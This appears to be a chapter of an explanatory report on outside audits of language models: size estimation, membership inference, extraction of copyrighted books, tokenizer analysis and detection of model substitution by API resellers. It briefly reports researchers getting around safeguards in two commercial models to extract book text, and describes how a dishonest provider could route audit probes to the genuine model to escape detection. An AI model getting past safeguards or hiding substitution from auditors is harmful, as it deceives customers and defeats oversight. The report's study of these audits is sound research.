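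A separate test compares two models. For each text, Nikolić averages the difference in their accuracy. If neither model had a real advantage, each text would be equally likely to favour either one, so randomly flipping the signs of the 37 differences would not change the total much. When fewer than 5% of random flips give a total as large as the real one, Nikolić concludes that the model with the higher accuracy is larger. Each text counts as one unit because a model that had read unusually many copies of *Moby Dick* would do better on the book's fragments of every length. Across 342 comparisons of open models, about 90% of the conclusions were right, and the test found about 90% of the pairs in which one model was larger.

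For closed models, which may be mixtures, Nikolić gives only a lower bound. It is the larger of half the estimate from the curve and the size of the largest dense model that the closed model beats in the direct test. The bounds are 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and 111 billion for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The direct test can't give a bound above 405 billion because no larger dense model was available.

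Nikolić reports that the lower bound held for all 16 open mixtures, but one case is doubtful. Nikolić lists WizardLM-2 8x22B at 176 billion parameters, which is 8 times 22, and gives a bound of 151 billion. Microsoft made that model from Mixtral 8x22B, which Li lists at 141 billion. If WizardLM-2 8x22B is also that size, the bound is too high. For the other 15 models, the bound was between 11% and 60% of the true size.

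The bounds are so loose that models with the same bound can differ greatly in size. Four open mixture-of-experts models have a bound of 111 billion parameters, but their true sizes range from 397 billion to one trillion. OpenAI's models may differ in size too, although Nikolić takes their repeated bound of 111 billion as a sign that OpenAI has held them to a fixed size.

The method also assumes that all developers' training data contain the famous texts to about the same extent. As evidence, Nikolić shows that models largely agree on which texts are easiest to continue. But they would still agree if one developer had trained on every text twice as often, and that difference would distort the estimate. A developer could also lower the estimate by training a model not to recite books.

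### Running costs

The older approach estimates size from speed and price. To produce a token, a server has to read the model's active parameters from memory, so the speed of a service limits how many active parameters the model can have. If the processors running a model can together read 24 trillion bytes a second, and a customer receives 100 tokens a second, the server can read at most 240 billion bytes per token, or 240 billion parameters at one byte each. If the provider has quantized the model to half a byte per parameter, the limit doubles to 480 billion. Some servers also produce several tokens each time they read the weights, which would raise the limit further. Most servers don't reach their maximum speed, so the model may be much smaller than the limit.

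Price gives a second clue. If a server costs $20 an hour and produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its customers, each million tokens costs about $2.80. If the provider charges $10 per million, an outsider who sees only that price can't tell whether the provider is earning a large margin on this model or a small one on a bigger model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has published the best-known estimates. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, argued that the leading models of late 2024 had about a tenth as many parameters as GPT-4, which he put at 1.8 trillion. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives Epoch's figures as about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Li, Epoch acknowledges an uncertainty of at least a factor of two. The comparison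 with GPT-4 is also weak because OpenAI has never published that model's size.

A later version number is not evidence of a larger model either. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, Epoch AI says it believes OpenAI built GPT-5 by doing more post-training (the stage after a model's initial training on text) on a smaller model than GPT-4.5.

### Comparing the estimates

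The methods give compatible estimates for GPT-4o. Its score of 65.4% on the knowledge questions converts to about 390 billion parameters, with an interval of roughly 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. Epoch's estimate of 200 billion falls inside that interval, and both figures are above Nikolić's lower bound of 111 billion. However, this agreement is a weak test of the methods because the interval is so wide.

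The results for GPT-4.1 mini are much further apart. Based on its score, Li's line gives about 500 billion parameters, with a lower limit near 156 billion, while Nikolić's curve gives 21 billion. Nikolić's figure could be too low if the model is a mixture of experts, but the curve underestimated none of the 16 open mixtures by more than a factor of about five, and even Li's lower limit is more than seven times Nikolić's figure. At least one of the methods is therefore further off on this model than its tests on open models would suggest. The methods also rank two larger models differently. Li's estimate is higher for GPT-4.1 than for Claude Opus 4.6, while Nikolić's curve makes Opus about seven times larger than GPT-4.1.

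An investigator can still use such methods to check a supplier's claim if the claimed size is far enough from the estimate. Suppose a company says that its assistant runs on its own ten-billion-parameter model, and the assistant scores 75% on the knowledge questions with retrieval turned off. Li's line predicts about 40% for a model of that size, and a score of 75% corresponds to a model about 150 times larger. The worst overestimate among Li's open models was a factor of 5.4. The company would have to explain where the extra knowledge came from, and an undeclared larger model would be an obvious possibility.

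## What can be learned about a model's training data?

Nikolić could use *Alice in Wonderland* to estimate a model's size because almost every large model has trained on it. Outsiders usually don't know whether a model has trained on a less famous text. A novelist may want to know whether a book was in the training data, a publisher may want to know whether the model can reproduce its articles, and a buyer may want to know how much of the data was in the buyer's language. Each question needs its own method. For example, a model may have trained on a novel without being able to reproduce a line of it.

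### Testing a single text

To decide whether a given text was in the training data, most methods of membership inference start from the loss, which is the average of the negative log probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the text. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss hints that the text was among them. But it may also mean that the text is easy to predict, as a standard legal notice is. Investigators therefore often compare the loss with that of a second model, the reference:

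score = loss under the target model − loss under the reference model

Suppose a news article has a loss of 2.1 under the target model and 2.6 under the reference model, so its score is 2.1 − 2.6 = −0.5. A legal notice has a loss of 1.4 under both, so its score is 0. Although the notice has the lower loss, the article is more likely to be a member (a text in the training data), because the target predicts the article better than the reference does.

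This calculation needs a log probability for every token of a text the investigator supplies. Most commercial APIs now return log probabilities only for tokens the model produces, as Ellis and colleagues reported, so the basic test doesn't work on them. Most evidence about how well the test works comes from open models.

Researchers often summarise a test's accuracy with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

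An average of this kind can hide whether a test is reliable enough to support an accusation. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, 100 of which were in the training data. One test correctly flags 60% of those 100 but wrongly flags 30% of the rest, producing 60 correct accusations and 2,970 false ones. Another flags only 5% of the 100 but just 0.01% of the rest, producing five correct accusations and about one false one. The second test looks nearly useless on average, but it is the only one the publisher could rely on. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate (the share of training items correctly flagged) at a fixed, low false-positive rate.

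### Results on language models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five scoring methods on the Pythia models, which were trained on a public dataset called the Pile. On the Pile as a whole, the best method had an AUC of 0.558 against the largest model, with 12 billion parameters. No method exceeded 0.6 on any type of text except computer code, where the highest AUC was 0.72. True-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate followed a similar pattern.

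They give two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a document was in a model's training data. First, developers usually train a large model on an enormous amount of text and show it most of that text only about once, so any one document leaves little trace. Second, documents outside the training data share wording with documents in it. In medical papers that were not in the training data, an average of 41% of seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in it.

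Membership is also ambiguous when a text differs slightly from the training copy. Duan and colleagues replaced one token in each training text with a random one and set the reference-based test to flag 10% of true non-members as members. It flagged fewer than 1% of the altered texts. The test can therefore point towards non-membership even when a developer trained on an almost identical copy of a document.

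Earlier studies had reported much better results, with AUCs above 0.7, but many had used texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and newer texts as non-members. Duan and colleagues reproduced this design with Wikipedia articles. The reference-based test had an AUC of 0.579 when both groups came from the same period. Replacing the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards raised it to 0.796, with the same model and test. The newer articles covered new subjects in new words and shared fewer than half as many seven-word sequences with the training data as the articles they replaced, so the test was largely detecting an article's age. A publisher who compares last year's articles with this year's can make the same mistake.

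These tests might have failed because they were too simple. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running one of the strongest known attacks. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each attack, they took a pool of texts and trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the reference models had therefore trained on any given text, so the target model's loss on that text could be compared with the losses of models that had trained on it and models that had not.

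Under normal training conditions, with each text used once, the highest AUC for detecting training texts was 0.699. For the largest model, it was 0.553. Repetition made training texts easier to detect. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

The attack did better than chance, but its results were poor even for the texts with the strongest scores. Of the top 1,000 texts, 713 were members of the training set and 287 (29%) were not. Picking at random would have yielded about 500 members.

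An outsider would do worse against a commercial model, because this attack requires training many similar models on data like the target's. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what less demanding attacks could achieve in the same setting. The limit may not apply to the largest commercial models, which are far bigger than any they tested. Hayes and colleagues found that bigger models leaked more when the amount of data was fixed, but leakage followed no steady trend when the data grew along with the model.

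More recent methods have not performed much better. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark built around OLMo 2, a model with publicly documented training data. Its members and non-members match on three characteristics, to avoid the kind of error that Duan and colleagues found, and it covers later stages of training as well as the first. The best attack had an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematical data was much easier to detect than any other type.

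### Pooling evidence and planting markers

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection of texts. A signal too weak to show whether the model was trained on one text can become convincing over thousands. In the version by Maini and colleagues, as described by Ti and colleagues, the investigator combines membership scores from many texts and applies a statistical test to the total.

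Suppose training on an article shifts its score by a tenth of the spread (standard deviation) between articles. For a single article, the AUC is then only about 0.53. But if the publisher averages the scores of 5,000 articles and compares them with the average for 5,000 similar ones that the developer can't have used, random variation in the difference falls to about a fiftieth of that spread. The shift is five times as large, and a difference that large would almost never happen by chance.

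Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, adapted the method to long documents and collections of documents by combining scores from individual paragraphs. They concluded that membership inference works on language models, but only when the investigator can present multiple documents.

A fair comparison set is hard to find. Pooling magnifies every consistent difference between the two groups, such as date, subject or editing. If a publisher compares published articles with unpublished drafts, a large enough sample will show a significant difference even if the developer trained on neither. A positive result also applies only to the collection as a whole, so it doesn't identify which articles the developer used.

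Marker texts can help detect whether a model trained on a document. Before publishing the document, its author generates 1,000 random sequences of words, inserts one chosen at random and keeps the other 999 private. The author later measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the loss is lowest on the published sequence, that is evidence that the model trained on the document, because otherwise there would be only a 1 in 1,000 chance of this result. The author therefore knows the test's false-positive rate in advance, whereas a publisher who compares old articles with new ones does not.

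Markers can't show whether a developer used data collected before the author planted them. They may also leave a trace too weak to detect. The results on repeated training suggest that a model is more likely to retain a marker that appears many times, but developers often remove duplicate text, and a filter for nonsense might delete the marker too. The author also needs log probabilities for supplied text, unless the model has learned the marker well enough to reproduce it.

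### Getting a model to reproduce a text

A model has memorised a text if its weights contain the text in some form. Extraction means getting the model to output it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that researchers generally accept an exact or nearly exact match as evidence of memorisation only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. Shorter matches can be common phrases or lucky guesses. A model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would still produce a particular run of 50 tokens only about 0.5% of the time, and a run of 100 about 0.003%.

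*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 Nasr and colleagues got an early version of ChatGPT to output passages of its training data, the longest of them slightly over 4,000 characters. Nasr's team didn't have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text in a large collection the company had probably used.

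Later studies measured how much of particular books a model had memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens at each position and calculating the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% for each correct token.

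Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. The researchers could generate a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from its first few words.

That calculation, like the basic membership test, doesn't work on most commercial APIs. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models using only their text output. They tried 13 books, and for each one supplied no more than a short opening passage. To exclude coincidences, they counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the right order. The results for the first *Harry Potter* novel were:

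| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. They used different settings for each model and mostly reported the best run, so the table does not rank the models by how much they have memorised. *Harry Potter* was also an unusually favourable case. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers recovered at least 94% of four books, all from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two of those were out of copyright.

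As a check, the team tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models were trained, and none could continue its opening. The 100-word minimum also excluded imitations. When GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and similar events but reproduced no passage long enough to count. Its output showed that the model had learned the story, which it could have done from summaries and reviews.

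A dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) centres on the length of the match. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) three models on some books, then asked them to write passages of other books from plot summaries. Across 81 test books, they reported that a model could reproduce as much as 85% to 90% of a book. Cooper, who also worked on the two studies of whole books described above, argues that this figure is invalid. It includes any match of five or more consecutive words, such as "two cups on the table", anywhere in the book. The models also wrote 100 versions of every passage, producing roughly 100 times as much text as the book contains, which created many opportunities for chance matches.

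Cooper also objects that the summaries may have given away some of the wording, and that the researchers didn't test books the models couldn't have seen. The researchers did remove matches of five words or more with the summary, but shorter shared phrases could remain. Without that test, nobody can say how much of the 85% to 90% is due to memorisation. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, some hundreds of words long, are genuine extraction. The question matters in practice because people preparing copyright lawsuits have wanted to cite the headline figures.

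### Reading the mixture from a tokenizer

A tokenizer can reveal the proportions of languages and code in the data it was trained on. Nearly all modern language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in the data and merges it into a new token. It then recounts the pairs and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The resulting list of merges is in effect a ranking of pairs by frequency, and *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed how to estimate the proportions from it.

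Suppose a tokenizer's data contained only English and Python code, with these pair counts per thousand characters:

| Pair | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 25 | 5 |
| space + space | 0 | 40 |
| i + n | 20 | 10 |

Let a be the share of English. If the first merge is "th", that pair must have been at least as common as the double space:

25a + 5(1 − a) ≥ 40(1 − a)

so a is at least 58.3%. If the second merge is the double space, it must have been at least as common as "in":

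40(1 − a) ≥ 20a + 10(1 − a)

so a is at most 60%. Two merges are enough to put the share of English between 58.3% and 60%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, each of which adds more constraints. Hayase and colleagues estimate the pair counts from sample texts in each category, then use a standard optimisation method to find the proportions that fit the whole list best.

In tests on tokenizers built from known mixtures of five natural languages, the method's typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For mixtures of five kinds of English data, such as books, web pages and code, it was about 1.3 points, because pair frequencies differ less between these kinds of data than between languages. The error also depends on the sample texts used to estimate pair counts. In a test with ten languages, using Wikipedia articles as samples for a tokenizer built from web pages raised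 the typical error from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

Many companies publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate their costs, and an investigator can analyse them without querying the model. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was 63% code and 3% non-English text, while the data for GPT-4o's was 39% non-English. The tokenizer for the first two generations of Claude was trained on data that was about 58% code. Anthropic did not publish Claude 3's tokenizer, so it can't be analysed this way.

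Percentages estimated from a tokenizer describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Meta reported that the first LLaMA's training data was about 82% general web text and 4.5% books. Hayase and colleagues estimated that its tokenizer's data was 11% web text and 23% books. They suggest that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture, with more books because books use more standard vocabulary.

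Developers also reuse tokenizers. OpenAI used the same one for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its merges can't show whether the training data changed between the two models. Llama 3's tokenizer begins with 100,000 merges copied from GPT-3.5's. Hayase and colleagues analysed only the 27,744 merges that Meta had added, because the full list would mostly have reflected OpenAI's data.

### What the evidence can prove

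Reproducing a long, rare passage is strong evidence that the passage was in the training data, because there is no other plausible way for the model to have learned it. It does not show that the rest of the work was in the data, and Ahmed and colleagues make that broader claim only for the four books they recovered almost whole. For the others, they claim only that the extracted passages were in the data. Nor does reproduction show where the developer got the text, which could have come from a licensed copy, a pirated one or a website that quoted the passage. When testing a finished product, an investigator must also rule out retrieval, since the application may have looked the passage up.

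Failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that it was absent. In the same study, all four models failed to reproduce both *The Duchess War*, a novel in Books3, and the novel published after their training. The result alone can't show whether a model never trained on *The Duchess War* or trained on it without memorising it. A refusal is even less informative. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but starting from later chapters could produce text missing from the first attempt.

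Hayes and colleagues also found a gap between detecting training texts and extracting them. Of the 1,000 texts with the strongest scores in their membership test, 713 were in the training data, but the researchers could extract none of these in a realistic number of attempts. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Their model had only 140 million parameters, and larger models memorise more, but the result shows that training a model on a text does not always make the text recoverable.

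A membership score for a single text is a reason to investigate further, not proof that the model was trained on it. Dataset inference can support a claim that a collection was used in training if the comparison set is fair, and a marker text can support the same claim about the document that contained it. A tokenizer can show which languages and kinds of text its developer planned for, but not whether any particular work was in the data. None of these methods can prove that a developer did not use a text. Proving that would take the developer's own records, which are more detailed than the training-data summaries some laws require.

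## What is actually answering behind an API?

The methods for estimating a model's size or training data assume that the outsider knows which model is answering. If a reseller advertises GPT-5 but passes requests to something cheaper, the results describe the wrong model. Serving a different model from the one advertised is called model substitution. Customers can't see it directly, because the provider chooses which model name the API attaches to its responses.

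### Asking the model

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is, but the answer is weak evidence. *A new Chinese AI model calls itself ChatGPT* (Danshyna, 2024) reported that DeepSeek V3 was identifying itself as OpenAI's GPT-4. In TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT*, a writer asked DeepSeek whether it was smarter than Google's Gemini, and the model referred to itself several times as ChatGPT. When another editor asked directly whether it was ChatGPT, it answered that it was DeepSeek-V3.

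This doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's models, though the TechRadar writer took it as proof. A model predicts its own name from its training text, and by 2024 the web was full of conversations in which an assistant introduced itself as ChatGPT. A model could learn to do the same from those conversations without its developer ever sending a request to OpenAI.

Such mistakes are common. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 closed or remotely hosted models named the wrong developer, and some gave several wrong answers. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic. In *STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial questioning, most false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An answer of "OpenAI" is therefore weak evidence of who built a model, because models from many developers give it.

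When a model misidentifies itself, the answer may still point to its base model. One of the models that claimed to be DeepSeek came from TNG Tech, a German company that makes models by merging DeepSeek's.

Some newer models identify themselves more reliably. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) questioned four reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, through their APIs. The models gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, with four confused answers and two refusals. None gave its exact model name, so a customer who paid for a large model couldn't tell from these answers whether a smaller one from the same family had replied.

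### Anonymous models

OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, sometimes lists a model without naming its maker. Outsiders guess who made it, and the maker usually identifies itself later, which shows how accurate the guesses were.

Hunter Alpha appeared there on 11 March 2026. The Tribune's *Mystery AI model revealed to be Xiaomi’s* reports that the chatbot described itself as Chinese and said its training data ended in May 2025, the same date that DeepSeek's chatbot gave. It declined to name its developer. Its listing advertised one trillion parameters and room for a million tokens at once, which matched press expectations of DeepSeek's next model, V4. Many observers concluded that it was V4. A week later Xiaomi, the smartphone and electric car company, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its own MiMo-V2-Pro. The clues that had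 pointed to DeepSeek fitted other Chinese developers equally well.

Ox Alpha followed on 20 August. In its *Ox Alpha* listing, OpenRouter said only that a third party had built the model and wished to remain anonymous. Politis' *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha* lists Microsoft, Google, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Z.ai among the guesses. On 26 August Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, confirmed that it had built the model. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) gives its size as 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active.

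Asking Ox Alpha about itself would not have helped identify it. *Ox Alpha is GLM*, a blog post by the marketing company DEJAN, published what appeared to be the model's hidden system prompt, with instructions to call itself only "ox-alpha" and describe its developer as undisclosed. Any operator can write such instructions, or tell a model to give a false name.

The tokenizer provided better evidence. Most APIs report how many tokens a request used, because customers pay by the token. Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so matching counts over many varied texts suggest that two services share a tokenizer. Before Z.ai's announcement, International Business Times' *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* reported that Ox Alpha's counts were nearly identical to those of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, differing only by what looked like a standard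 wrapper around each request. One analysis found a match in all 30 cases.

Yet Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reported that a competing analysis of the tokenizer pointed to Microsoft. Even a perfect match would not have identified the developer, because developers reuse one another's tokenizers. Meta, for example, built Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's. According to Politis, a deliberately malformed request produced an error message that pointed to Z.ai's systems. Such a message can identify the company running the servers, but that company may be hosting someone else's model. Z.ai had also released a model anonymously before, when it tested GLM-5 as Pony Alpha in February.

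Users were sending code to a company they couldn't identify. OpenRouter's page said the provider kept their data, while OpenCode, a coding tool that also offered the model, said it did not. Hindustan Times' *Mystery AI model Ox Alpha draws developers with free access* notes that ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba also launched models in 2026 without at first claiming credit for them.

### Matching answers to a catalogue

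DEJAN also identified Ox Alpha as a GLM model from its writing style, by compressing its text together with text from known models. Two texts that share phrasing compress into a smaller file than two that don't. Fingerprint classifiers use writing style to identify models more systematically.

LLMmap, a classifier by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, sends a service a small set of questions chosen because models answer them differently. It turns the answers into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, and finds the nearest point in a catalogue of known models. For example, if the catalogue holds model A at (0, 0) and model B at (6, 8), an unknown service at (3, 1) is about 3.2 from A and 7.6 from B, so the classifier identifies it as A.

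If the service runs a model that isn't in the catalogue, at (30, 40), that model is 50 units from A and 40 from B. The classifier therefore names B, although the model is nothing like B. To catch this, an investigator needs to compare the distance with the one the genuine model usually gets, as well as check the name.

LLMmap has to send its own questions, which costs money and can alert the provider. *READER* (Liu, Mu et al., 2026) instead works on ordinary traffic, such as a company's existing logs. It runs each prompt and response through an open model, then averages that model's internal vectors for the response and measures how they drift from the beginning of the response to the end. A simple classifier, trained on labelled responses from every candidate model, uses these measurements to give each candidate a probability.

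A single response is rarely enough to identify a model, but many responses together can be. If each response favours the right model over its closest rival by only 3 to 2, then 20 independent responses favour it by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. Liu and colleagues tested READER on 100 candidate models, using 50,000 responses to 500 varied prompts for AI agents. It identified the right model 50.4% of the time from one response and 96.2% of the time from 100. The strongest competing methods reached 33.0% and 79.0%, and random guessing would be right 1% of the time. LLMmap was not designed for varied prompts, and a version adapted to them reached 52.2% with 100 responses.

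With 100 responses, the classifier confused only models of the same family. A company can therefore use its logs to detect a change of developer more reliably than a switch to a smaller version of the same model. The test conditions were also favourable, because all the models used the same sampling settings (which control the randomness in choosing each token) and the right answer was always among the 100 candidates. Liu and colleagues also found limits when they shortened the responses or switched to mathematics questions without retraining the classifier.

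### Comparing two sets of answers

Often a customer only needs to check that the model is the promised one, not identify it. A two-sample test can do this without a catalogue by comparing the service's answers with those from a trusted reference, such as the developer's own API or a copy of the public weights that the customer runs. Because language models choose tokens partly at random, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. The test therefore checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain.

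Suppose a customer asks for the name of a fruit five times from each source. The reference answers "apple" every time. The service answers "apple" once and "pear" four times. The customer first needs a number for how different the two sets are. One measure, called the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of answers within each set with the similarity between the sets:

difference = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the service) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

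Two identical answers have a similarity of 1 and two different ones have a similarity of 0, with each answer's match with itself included. The average similarity is 1 within the reference, 17/25, or 0.68, within the service, and 5/25, or 0.2, between the two sets. The difference is 1 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.28.

To find out whether 1.28 is unusually large, the customer puts all ten answers in one pile and divides them into two groups of five in every possible way. If both sources run the same model, the labels "reference" and "service" are arbitrary, and the real division should look like any other. There are 252 possible divisions:

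| How the four pears fall | Difference | Number of divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Two in each group | 0 | 120 |
| Three in one group and one in the other | 0.32 | 120 |
| All four in one group | 1.28 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 252 divisions, or 4.8%, give a difference as large as the real one. At the usual 5% threshold, the customer would reject the idea that the two sources behave alike. If the service had answered "pear" only three times, the figure would have been about 17%, and the customer could not have rejected that idea.

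Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed this approach for language model APIs in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). Long answers are rarely identical, so their test counts partial matches. It also uses many prompts and shuffles answers only among those to the same prompt, so that differences between prompts don't distort the result. A real test uses a large random sample of the possible shuffles because there are too many to list.

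Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that serve a particular model) offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the reference weights. The comparison was fair because those weights are public. But the test cannot distinguish a host that served another model from one that used a quantized copy or different software.

### The shadow API audit

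A shadow API is an unofficial service that resells access to a named model without documenting where its answers come from. Customers use these services because official APIs can be expensive or unavailable in their country. The most detailed study of them is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

Zhang and colleagues began with 2,113 papers from two 2024 research conferences, all with public code. Of 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 called at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched public code for those APIs' web addresses and eventually identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had shut down by the time the paper was written.

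They then tested three of the services, which they label A, E and H, between September and December 2025. Each offered the same eight models, making 24 endpoints. LLMmap named the wrong model for 11 of these, or 45.83%:

| Model advertised | Closest match | Services |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
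| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A, E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | A |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |

Another three endpoints (12.5%) matched the right model but were more than 1.25 times as far from it as the official API was.

To measure LLMmap's error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a substitute model. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-positive rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail, so chance can't explain 11 failures. However, the trial covered only three advertised models and three kinds of substitution, so it gives no error rate for other models, such as GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5-mini.

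Only four of the 11 failures matched a model from another developer, while the other seven matched a different model from the same developer.

Services A and H appeared to serve DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason before answering, in place of DeepSeek-Reasoner. That swap would save a provider money, and A's accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 38.89 percentage points below the official DeepSeek-Reasoner's. The finding that customers who paid for GPT-5-mini received GPT-5 may be a classifier error, because the two models are similar and a provider has no obvious reason to make that swap.

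The match between the two GPT-5 endpoints and GLM-4-9B, a small open model, is also doubtful. The endpoints were 20.88 and 23.50 units from GLM-4-9B, while the official GPT-5 was 13.14 from its own catalogue entry. Their accuracy on AIME was only 2 to 8 points below the official model's, a much smaller gap than Zhang and colleagues would expect from a nine-billion-parameter model. Qwen2.5-7B, which they tested separately, solved 3.33% of the problems. The endpoints may have been running a stronger model that was missing from the catalogue.

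Zhang and colleagues also applied Model Equality Testing, using prompts from four benchmarks. The answers differed from the official API's in 40 of 66 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about three. In their own trial the test missed 18.67% of substitutions, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The result can depend on the prompts, as Service H's GPT-5 passed with AIME prompts but failed with GPQA prompts.

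The largest loss of accuracy came from endpoints that LLMmap had matched to the right model. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%, while the three shadow versions averaged about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the providers may have served the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short to save money, but they did not confirm this. The three services agreed with the official answers at nearly the same rate (49.57% to 49.65%), so they may share a cause, such as a common upstream supplier or the same way of handling requests.

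Zhang and colleagues draw three conclusions from these kinds of evidence. A drop in accuracy or a failed two-sample test shows only that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one. A fingerprint match to another model is evidence of substitution but not proof. They use "deceptive model claim" when a service sells an endpoint under one model's name but its fingerprint matches another model. They state that this does not establish intent; a reseller might itself have been deceived by its supplier.

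Across the 24 endpoints, price did not predict the loss of accuracy. Service H charged 1.09 times the official price for the model it sold as GPT-4o-mini, which resembled Qwen2.5-7B. These results cover three services, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend them to the other 14.

### How a substitution can escape detection

It is unclear whether a quantized copy of the promised model counts as a different model. The copy is derived from the original and behaves almost the same way, so a classifier will usually identify it as the promised model. A two-sample test may detect the change with enough samples, but it can't show that quantization caused it. Whether the customer has grounds for complaint depends on what the provider promised.

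A router can hide a substitution by applying it to only some requests. Suppose the genuine model answers a question with "pear" 50% of the time and a cheaper one does so 80% of the time. If the provider sends every request to the cheaper model, the gap is 30 percentage points. If it sends one request in five, the share of "pear" answers rises only to 56%, and the customer needs about 30 times as many answers to detect the gap. Irregular response times can also be a clue. In about a third of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, the shadow API's response times varied more than twice as much as the official API's, though overloaded servers and repeated requests could also have caused this.

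Models also change over time. If a customer collects reference answers in January and tests a reseller in March, an official update in February can make an honest reseller look dishonest. The customer should query the official API and the reseller during the same period. A reseller can change suppliers the day after passing a test, so Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few checks daily or every few thousand requests.

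A dishonest provider that recognises LLMmap's questions can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. Ordinary-looking prompts make this harder, and READER avoids the problem by using traffic that the customer would have sent anyway. Even so, a provider could train a substitute to imitate the genuine model's answers, and the closer the imitation, the harder it is for any text-based test to detect.

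### Hardware attestation

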